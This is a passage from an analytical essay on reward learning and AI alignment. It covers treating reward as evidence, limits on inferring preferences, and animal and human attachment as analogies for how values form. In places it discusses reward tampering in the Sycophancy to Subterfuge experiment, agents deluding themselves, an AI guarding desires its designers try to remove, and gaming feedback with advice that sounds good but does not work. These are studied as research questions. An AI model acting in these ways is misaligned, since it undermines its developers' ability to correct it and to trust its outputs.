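These models do not quite meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task has still finished the task, and it had no option to take the reward without doing the work. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of easier ways to cheat, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both a model that wants approval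 for its own sake and one that wants approval to avoid being retrained.

But the results do weaken Turner's argument about the button. His robot did not reason about reward, so training had no such reasoning to strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them. More training may not remove the tendency to follow the grader. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can earn as much as one that does what its developers intended, so the reward does not favour the second.

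### Reward as evidence about something hidden

Designers could instead build an agent for which reward is only a clue. In this approach, an unknown quantity θ fixes what is valuable, and the agent never observes it directly. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these after every observation by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × P(observation | θ)

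It then chooses the action with the highest expected value,

Σ (probability of θ) × (value of the action if θ is true),

where the sum runs over every possible θ.

Suppose a person prefers either walks or quiet evenings, and the agent considers both equally likely. The preferred activity is worth 1 and the other 0. The designer has told the agent that people smile 80% of the time at the preferred activity and 30% of the time at the other. If the person smiles on a walk, the probability that they prefer walks rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the agent tapes a picture of a smile over its camera, it will see a smile whatever the person prefers, so the probability stays at 50%.

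An agent that valued the signal itself would welcome the picture, but this agent would be worse off with it. If it has to choose an activity now, it expects a value of 0.5. If it can first watch the person on one walk, it will choose correctly 75% of the time on average, so it expects 0.75. It therefore has a reason to keep the camera clean. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain of what the person prefers, so an agent that is confident and wrong may see little value in being corrected. Once the agent puts the probability that the person prefers walks above about 78%, no single reaction to a walk can change its choice, and it would give up nothing to observe one more.

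Daniel Dewey proposed a design of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that a reinforcement learner will pursue its rewards whether or not it achieves what its designers meant by them. He suggested instead giving the agent a range of possible utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes, and a probability for each given what the agent has seen. The designer has to supply those probabilities. If they depend on something the agent can influence, such as what people say they want next year, the agent may be able to choose what it learns. Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues called such a learning process "riggable" in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). To avoid this, θ must be a fact that the agent's actions do not affect, such as what people want before the agent changes them.

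Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem as a two-player game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows its parameters, θ. In one example they make office supplies, and the human values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the human did that here, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by choosing actions that teach the robot, and the robot has to interpret them as teaching.

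The same group then applied the idea to a reward written by a designer, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assumed that the reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind but gives little information about others. A simulated robot had learned about grass and dirt paths before it met lava, which its designer had never considered. It treated the value of lava as uncertain and, because it planned cautiously, went round it. An agent that regarded smiles this way would treat them as good evidence of how well ordinary lives were going, but as doubtful evidence about lives nobody had yet lived, such as one with a permanently fixed smile.

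### Signals that mislead

The evidence can be false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that observe a reward that may differ from the true one. They proved that without further assumptions, any agent's worst possible loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst agent imaginable.

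An agent can judge rewards more reliably if it learns about each situation from several others. If at most q situations give false readings and at least 2q + 1 provide information about any given situation, the true readings always outnumber the false ones. With two corrupt situations, five sources are enough. A person with a fixed smile would report perfect happiness, but the agent could also consult relatives, doctors and what the person said beforehand. The guarantee fails if the agent can corrupt most of the sources, as an agent that had taken over the world presumably could.

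The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) applies a similar idea to human minds in *Evidentialism about Reward*, which compares reward to perception. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the distance is not a fact about the retina. Likewise, he argues, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*, and people pursue this quantity rather than the signal. Someone who knows that a reward is artificial can discount it, as they would an optical illusion. Someone who wants a doughnut can want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before tasting it.

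De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can work this way without calculating any probabilities. If the agent stores a separate value for each situation and the signal is right on average at every step, random errors average out and the agent's estimates converge on the true values. Suppose a salad is worth 0.6 and each taste gives a reading that is typically off by 0.3 in either direction. After 900 tastes, the average reading is typically off by only 0.01.

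The condition fails when the signal consistently errs in one direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose true goal is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut is worth 0.2 but the signal reads 0.9 on average, eating more doughnuts only makes the agent more certain of the wrong value. Reading the label helps only because the agent already believes that calories matter. Smiles would mislead an agent in the same way if people smiled at flattery as well as friendship, unless it had some other reason to distrust smiles at flattery.

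Hidden rewards also make it harder to judge how well an agent is doing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes how to replace the hidden reward with the agent's expectation of it, which turns the problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The replacement preserves the agent's expected total reward, but it means judging the agent against another that is equally ignorant about what is valuable. An agent could match that one and still do far worse than an agent that knew what was valuable.

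### Hibbard's later designs

Hibbard himself had moved in this direction by 2011, when he answered Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They had imagined a *delusion box* that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that a reinforcement learner would use it to show itself the highest possible reward. Hibbard replied with the example of his dogs. He could not see them, but from his model of the world, which he had learned from observations, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He would avoid any delusion that stopped him knowing how they really were.

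Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the state of that model. In his main example, three hidden switches follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them breaks it. The agent sees two of the switches and earns 1 point whenever its action matches the third. It can also use a delusion box to see whatever it likes. After 69 steps in the box, there is an even chance that it has missed at least one break in the pattern, and its guesses get worse. He proved that this agent would not use the box.

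The proof depends on the agent's need for new information. Hibbard notes that if the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no use for its observations, so it would lose nothing by deluding itself. He also says he has shown only examples, without a proof for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent would later match to some part of the model. But the model may represent John's health, the doctor's opinion of it and the entry in his medical record. These usually agree, so the agent could attach its goal to the wrong one, much as the labelled smiles could fit more than one category.

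In his 2014 book, Hibbard proposed that the agent should use its model to simulate people and ask them how much they value each possible future. It would simulate people as they are before it acts, so it could not score well by making them easier to please. This answers Robin Lee Powell's objection about pleasure centres better than continual relearning did, because people today would mostly reject the procedure. But the proposal ties the future to the opinions of people who have not experienced it, and it requires accurate simulations of individuals, which current models cannot provide. The agent also has to interpret the simulated answers, because people can answer out of politeness or misunderstand the question.

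### What no amount of data can settle

Every design that treats reward as evidence needs a rule connecting the evidence to θ. In the example with walks and quiet evenings, the designer's rule was that people smile more when they get what they want. Suppose the agent now sees somebody smile on 80% of walks and 30% of quiet evenings. The person may like walks and smile when content, or dislike walks and smile when uncomfortable, as many people do. Both explanations predict these same smile rates, so an agent using Bayes' rule will never learn which is right by watching longer.

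Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the product of what the person wants and how the person turns those wants into choices. Here are three explanations for why somebody always chooses a walk over a snack.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Prediction |
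|---|---|---|
| Walks | Picks what they want most | Walk |
| Snacks | Picks what they want least | Walk |
| Neither | Walks out of habit | Walk |

Any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. An agent that observes people's choices therefore can't infer anything about what they want unless it assumes something about how they choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. Reversing both the wants and the method of choosing turns the first explanation into the second and makes the description barely longer. Explanations like the third, which describe the behaviour without attributing any wants, are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account of a person includes impatience, forgetfulness and many other quirks, so it is probably more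 complicated than these explanations. The agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, such as that people who express regret have probably made a mistake.

Even an agent with correct assumptions about how people choose may not learn exactly what they want. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function. The earlier choice between a snack and a walk illustrates the problem. At γ = 0.95, the snack was worth 10.5 and the walk was worth 11.6, from 0.2 in the first week and 0.6 in each later week. Another person might get 2.1 from the walk itself and 0.5 from each later week, whether fit or not. For them, the walk is also worth 2.1 + 0.5 × 19 = 11.6, and the snack is still worth 10.5.

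These two people would make the same choice, with the same strength of preference, so their choices cannot show whether they value fitness or walking. The agent does not need to know which they value while walking makes people fit, because a walk is right for both. Skalse and colleagues show that some ambiguity of this kind is harmless as long as the agent applies what it learned in the environment where it learned it. But suppose an injury means that walking no longer makes anybody fit. The walk is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.7 to the first person, who should take the snack. It is still worth 11.6 to the second, who should walk. A powerful AI would change the world in many such ways, and an agent that had learned only from choices in the old world would have to guess which of the two a person valued.

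Wrong assumptions about how people choose can do more damage than missing data. Skalse and Abate found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that standard methods for inferring what people want can tolerate some of these errors, but not a wrong discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. If the agent overestimates how much people care about next year, it may conclude from their snacking that they dislike being healthy.

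In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulations to test whether an agent could learn people's biases as it goes along. They had to add an assumption, either that the agent already knows what people want in some tasks or that people are close to rational. The method sometimes worked better than a fixed assumption about people's biases, but errors in the learned model of how people plan cancelled much of the benefit.

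None of these theorems makes it impossible to learn what people value, since people do it with each other all the time. Someone who sees a friend grimace at a dentist's drill does not conclude that the friend enjoys pain, or that the visit was a mistake. People can infer this because they start with similar assumptions about faces, choices and regrets, and many of those assumptions come from having similar minds. A language model may pick up the same assumptions from human writing, and could then predict fairly well what a grimace means. Its designers would still have to make it use that understanding to decide what to pursue.

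## What human attachment shows

In his message of 30 May 2003, Hibbard offered babies as evidence that elaboration works. A baby starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and comes to love one woman by building a model of her and her surroundings. Adults refuse substitutes, such as the doll and tape recording in Hibbard's example.

Human attachment is his best evidence, because people are the only learners we know of that began with simple rewards and ended up with human values. But it supports his design only if babies develop those values by the route he describes and that route reliably leads to a person.

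### How a cue comes to matter

The first part of the route is established neuroscience. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells with temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its expectations step by step. At first the cells fired when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and stopped responding to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped when it was due.

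Suppose the juice is worth 1. The difference between what the monkey gets and what it expects is 1 when the juice is a surprise, 0 when expected juice arrives and −1 when expected juice doesn't arrive. The cells' activity follows the same pattern. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that this activity also causes learning. Rats that already expect sugar after one cue normally learn little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. When the researchers switched on the dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the second cue too. Neuroscientists still disagree about exactly what the signal encodes, but few doubt that it drives learning.

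A cue that gains value this way is a *learned reinforcer*. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for poker chips they could exchange for grapes. A mother's footsteps could presumably become valuable to a baby in the same way.

But learned reinforcers lose their value when they stop leading to reward. If a child loved its mother only as a learned reinforcer, that love should fade once the child can find its own food and warmth. Most adults still love mothers who no longer provide either, so something else must sustain that love.

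### Shards

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values consist of *shards*, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Suppose a friend's smile triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve the friend.

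This would explain why Hibbard refuses the doll. A friendship shard grows out of thoughts about the friend, so a plan's score depends on what happens to the friend. A plan to replace the friend with a doll that smiles all day scores badly, even if the doll would produce more reward. Turner made a similar argument about the rubbish-clearing robot and its reward button.

Shard theory is a hypothesis, and its account of learning is incomplete. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning and found that it resembles conditioning in its emphasis on context but leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who decides on reflection that loyalty matters may start to show loyalty to people they have never met. The theory also leaves open which thoughts a reward will strengthen. A baby rewarded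 while paying attention to a blanket may come to value the blanket.

### Cloth mothers and red boxes

In *The Nature of Love* (1958), the psychologist Harry Harlow tested what infant love depends on. Many psychologists of the time thought that a baby loves its mother because she feeds it. Harlow took eight newborn macaque monkeys from their mothers and gave each of them two artificial mothers. One was a bare wire figure, and the other was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and soft towelling. The wire figure supplied milk to four of the monkeys, and the cloth figure supplied it to the other four.

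Both groups soon spent most of the day on the cloth figure and seldom more than an hour or two on the wire one. The monkeys fed by the wire figure went to it to drink and then returned to the cloth one. When Harlow frightened them with a toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth figure.

If the monkeys' love came from crediting the mother that gave them milk, the four fed by the wire mother should have loved it. Softness evidently has a strong innate value of its own. This fits Hibbard's account, since he put touch first on his list, but the monkeys had become attached to a block of wood covered in cloth.

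One of Harlow's infant monkeys was born before its cloth mother's face was ready, so it spent 180 days with a figure whose head was a plain ball. When Harlow then gave it two cloth mothers with painted faces, it turned their heads to the blank side, and did so again each time the experimenters turned them back. As Hibbard would expect, the infant had learned what a mother looks like, but from the wrong object, a cloth figure with no face.

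Bad experiences did not correct the mistake either. Leonard Rosenblum and Harlow reported in 1963 that infant monkeys whose cloth mother sometimes blasted them with compressed air spent more time clinging to it than infants with a harmless one. The blasts frightened the infants, and frightened monkeys go to their mother even when she caused the fear.

Chicks can make the same kind of mistake. In *imprinting*, a newly hatched bird learns to recognise and follow a particular object, normally its mother. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, 15 minutes of looking at a conspicuous object is enough to create a preference for it, and chicks in laboratories have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer displays. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that movement and sound attract them most. In a farmyard,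 these cues usually lead a chick to a hen.

Chicks have also evolved a bias that helps them find the right object. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an innate tendency to approach anything with eyes and a mouth in their natural arrangement. When researchers destroyed a region of the chicks' forebrain, the birds lost their learned preference for a coloured box but kept part of their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained chicks with either a rotating stuffed fowl or a rotating red box lit from inside, and the chicks always approached the fowl more during training. In a 1985 experiment by Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn, chicks' preference for a stuffed fowl grew over their first day, whichever object they had trained on.

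The innate detector is crude, though. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* notes that it may respond to the heads of other birds and even of mammals that eat chicks. It still works because a chick usually sees its mother before it sees a predator. An AI with a crude detector of happiness could not rely on its surroundings in the same way, because it could fill them with whatever triggers the detector.

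Hibbard could object that his claim was about intelligent minds, and that chicks and newborn monkeys have hardly begun to model the world. Children do become harder to satisfy with substitutes. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy objects. When the object was a toy or blanket the child slept with every night, most children wanted the original back, and a few refused to let it be copied. A perfect copy would have the same feel and smell, so these children valued more than the sensations that had presumably started the attachment.

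This supports Hibbard's claim that simple rewards can lead to love for one particular individual, although the individual here is a blanket. The children know that it isn't a person, and they don't love it any less. Better understanding lets a mind tell the object it loves from a copy, but doesn't show that the mind should have loved something else.

### Why care does not wear off

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argued that care for others arises without a special mechanism. A brain cannot experience every situation, so it has to predict reward from its internal descriptions of situations. Its description of "you in pain" overlaps heavily with its description of "me in pain", so it predicts some negative reward for both. This would explain why people feel more for those who resemble them, and why rats will give up food if the lever that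 delivers it also shocks another rat.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Steven Byrnes replied that ordinary learning would soon remove this kind of empathy. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but one bite is enough to correct that expectation. Similarly, a brain that predicts pleasure when someone else eats chocolate will learn to stop predicting it when no pleasure follows. If the prediction starts at 0.5 and each disappointment reduces it by 10%, it falls below 0.05 after 22 of them.

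In the comments on his essay, Millidge agreed that people lose some empathy through repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain turns the signal into real reward, perhaps positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. So both of them proposed an extra mechanism.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought no such mechanism was needed, because being nice to people almost always benefits us and the brain is correct to expect that. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change, and that teenagers are notorious for neglecting their parents' well-being even while they depend on it. If the commenter is right, that is a problem for Hibbard's design, because a superintelligent machine might no longer gain anything from being nice.

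### A learned detector of other people

Byrnes set out his own mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts without knowledge of the world, and a steering part, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and follows rules written in the genes. The steering part produces the rewards. It has no innate way of knowing which brain cells will come to represent a friend called Zoe, yet the thought of Zoe in pain somehow has to reach it. Byrnes proposes that this happens as follows:

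1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to rough signs of a person, such as a face, a walk or a human voice, and switch on a signal that means "someone is here".
2. Attention moves to that person. A learned predictor works out which thoughts accompany the signal, and these come to include Zoe's name and the sound of her car.
3. The predictor can then switch on the signal by itself, so it responds when someone merely thinks about Zoe.
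4. The predictor learns only while the senses are detecting a person. At other times it still responds, but it does not change.
5. When the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling it represents at that moment is one that it associates with Zoe, and circuits that have learned to recognise its own pleasure and distress now respond to hers.
6. The steering part turns Zoe's apparent feeling into a reward. If Zoe is a friend, her pleasure feels good. If she is an enemy, her distress does.

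Step 4 stops the learning that would otherwise weaken empathy. Suppose the thought of Zoe, who is abroad, produces a signal of 0.8. If the brain treated her absence as an error and reduced the signal by 10% each time, the signal would fall to about 0.1 after 20 such thoughts. With learning switched off, the signal stays at 0.8.

In simplified form, the reward in step 6 is

reward = friendship × importance × apparent feeling.

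If Zoe is a friend (+1), the occasion is moderately important (0.5) and she seems miserable (−0.8), the reward is −0.4. If she is an enemy (−1), the reward is +0.4.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. Someone who has just made eye contact with you is probably thinking about you, so the pleasure you detect in them at that moment is often a response to something you did.

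The evidence for these steps is uneven. Almost all animals behave differently towards their own species, and Johnson and colleagues found in 1991 that, within about an hour of birth, human babies follow a face-like pattern further than a scrambled one. Byrnes is very confident of the first three steps and fairly confident of the next two, but describes the particular circuit in step 6 as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the brain the "someone is here" signal is. In the conclusion to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he estimates that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but practically none directly about what makes the brain produce those rewards.

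If Byrnes is right, babies start with much more than Hibbard's list, because their genes also supply a mechanism for detecting other minds and a rule for caring about what it detects. His proposed circuit is a detailed suggestion of what Yudkowsky thought reinforcement alone would leave out.

### Rewards for what an agent thinks

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and what happens around it. A *non-behaviorist* reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. A behaviorist penalty for lying applies only when somebody detects the lie, so it teaches the agent to avoid getting caught. Guilt, by contrast, can penalize a person for a lie that nobody detects.

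The same essay illustrates this with a spider. If the brain produced fear only when a spider was in view, closing your eyes would bring relief, and people would soon learn to deal with spiders that way. They stay frightened with their eyes closed because the thought of the spider also triggers fear. Likewise, believing that a friend is suffering hurts even when the friend is out of sight.

Byrnes tests the idea with an extreme thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An all-powerful being offers him a button that puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to affect him, and in return saves 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, the button destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know, because thinking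 about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI with a behaviorist reward would receive no penalty, and each small misdeed that went unnoticed would teach it to try a larger one.

One commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing, and thought that more of human decency comes from the police and people's dependence on each other. Byrnes agreed. He was using kindness to show that such a reward is possible, without claiming that everyone has it. Another commenter pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting, and thought that modern compassion comes more from culture and argument than from instinct.

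Hibbard's recogniser is behaviorist in that it scores faces, voices and other outward expressions. If it never observes a stranger in a distant village, that person's misery does not lower the AI's reward. Byrnes's circuit works more like a recogniser that reads the agent's own beliefs. An agent that knew someone was miserable behind a permanently fixed smile would still be penalised for the misery. This improves on Hibbard's design if the circuit reads the beliefs correctly and the beliefs are accurate.

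But an agent can avoid unpleasant beliefs by not forming them. A commenter on Millidge's essay, for example, enjoys hamburgers and avoids thinking about how they are made. Byrnes also warns that non-behaviorist rewards are not safe in general, since curiosity is one of them and makes misalignment worse.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes adds that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. This resembles Yudkowsky's euphoride example, except that this AI does care how people feel. Byrnes thinks most people also have a drive for approval, which works against such behavior. It grows into pride, which includes respecting what other people want. On this account, Hibbard never considers drugging his wife partly because he would be ashamed to.

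Byrnes uses his own scrupulous honesty to consider whether pride would survive in a machine that nobody could catch misbehaving. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, which suggests that his honesty depends on some risk of exposure. But he feels the same when the other person would not mind the lie, and he is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, which suggests that he takes pride in honesty itself. He concludes that such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in certain set-ups.

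An AI with these drives could also become attached to the wrong objects. It might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria.

### Understanding without caring

People with psychopathy show that a mind can model others well but care little about them. James Blair and colleagues found in 1996 that psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners on a test of working out what characters in stories were thinking. The following year, they found that psychopathic prisoners had normal skin responses to threatening pictures but weaker responses than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress.

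People may have the ability to feel for others but not use it. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared.

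Nobody has settled what causes this. Millidge points out that psychopathy also involves blunted emotions, recklessness and trouble learning from punishment, and suspects a general fault in how the brain learns to predict reward. A commenter on Byrnes's essay blamed abusive childhoods, in which being nice brings no benefit. Either explanation is a problem for Hibbard's claim that elaboration is inevitable. Intelligence and an accurate model of other people would not be enough for elaboration, because it would also depend on details of the learning system if Millidge is right, or on upbringing if the commenter is right.

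### Refusing the drug

Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes describes this as a learned value overriding the brain's innate reward. Taking the drug would trigger that reward, but the value function of someone who has never tried it predicts that taking it would be bad, so they avoid it. Some people also change the reward itself. People recovering from alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and people addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect.

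A far-sighted reward maximiser might also refuse drugs, because addiction usually ends in misery. Refusing real drugs therefore doesn't show whether people want something besides pleasant experience. The philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine* avoids this problem because it gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that about 84% of the students he asked would not connect to it. Part of their reluctance may be attachment to the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, close to half chose to stay.

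Hibbard's AI might likewise refuse to freeze people's faces into smiles, but only if it judges plans by the values it has already learned rather than by the smile score it predicts.

An agent that protects its values can be a problem for its designers. Byrnes says he has never smoked because he does not want his desires to change, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could use the same tactic to preserve a desire that its designers were trying to remove. He counts refusing drugs as goal misgeneralisation, because the reward stands in for the designer in this comparison and the agent has ended up wanting something else.

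### When to stop learning

Byrnes argues that it is dangerous either to let an AI's desires keep changing as new rewards arrive or to stop them from changing. If learning continues, the agent's desires move ever closer to the reward as written, including its mistakes. This leads to specification gaming, such as forcing people to give good feedback.

If designers stop updating an agent's desires once they look good, the concepts behind those desires still change as the agent learns more about the world. Suppose designers fix "human flourishing" as an AI's goal, and the AI then thinks of something nobody has met before, which fits some of what people mean by flourishing and conflicts with the rest. A person would keep consulting their own feelings about it. The AI has no such feelings, so it might decide almost at random whether the new thing counts as flourishing. Its goal also depends on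 what it happened to learn before the designers stopped, which is hard to predict.

Imprinting shows what can happen when learning stops too early. *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* describes the attachment as irreversible after a short sensitive period in the first days of life, though some experiments have partly reversed it. This keeps a chick from following the next large bird it sees, but a chick raised with a red box may keep following the box.

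Stopping the learning later would not help if the AI learns the bad desire first. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because it observes people's annoyance when they catch a lie. He prefers to stop learning selectively. In his account of empathy, for example, the detector of other people learns only when somebody is there.

Some of the replies were more hopeful. One commenter thought that language models such as Claude already reason about strange cases much as people do, using moral intuitions absorbed from human writing. Another guessed that Byrnes's moral judgement, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude Opus 4's than to most people's. Byrnes agreed that current models are basically fine, and thought this was mainly because they imitate human text. He expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on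 later systems, and thinks that the most powerful ones may not learn by imitating human text at all.

By 2026 he had changed part of his view. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that he had overstated the link between pausing and kindness. Pausing by itself produces phobias, such as a fear of spiders that is never corrected. He now thinks people refuse to harm the distant aliens because their reward responds to the right thing, their belief about whether the aliens are happy.

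Byrnes leans towards letting an AI's desires keep changing, mainly because humans already live that way, and he hopes the AI would use its foresight to protect the values it considers important. Hibbard made a similar choice when he gave up his hard-wired recogniser. Byrnes currently favours building an AI that dislikes being confused, takes pride in honesty and tells people what it has worked out about the dangers of superintelligence. It would talk but not act, which would postpone some of the changes that could upset its values. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse.

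A commenter suggested making AIs averse to risk instead, so that they would choose a small, guaranteed payment over a gamble on taking control. Byrnes replied that an AI with that preference would also have a reason to give its owners advice that sounds good and earns the payment, even if the advice would not work.
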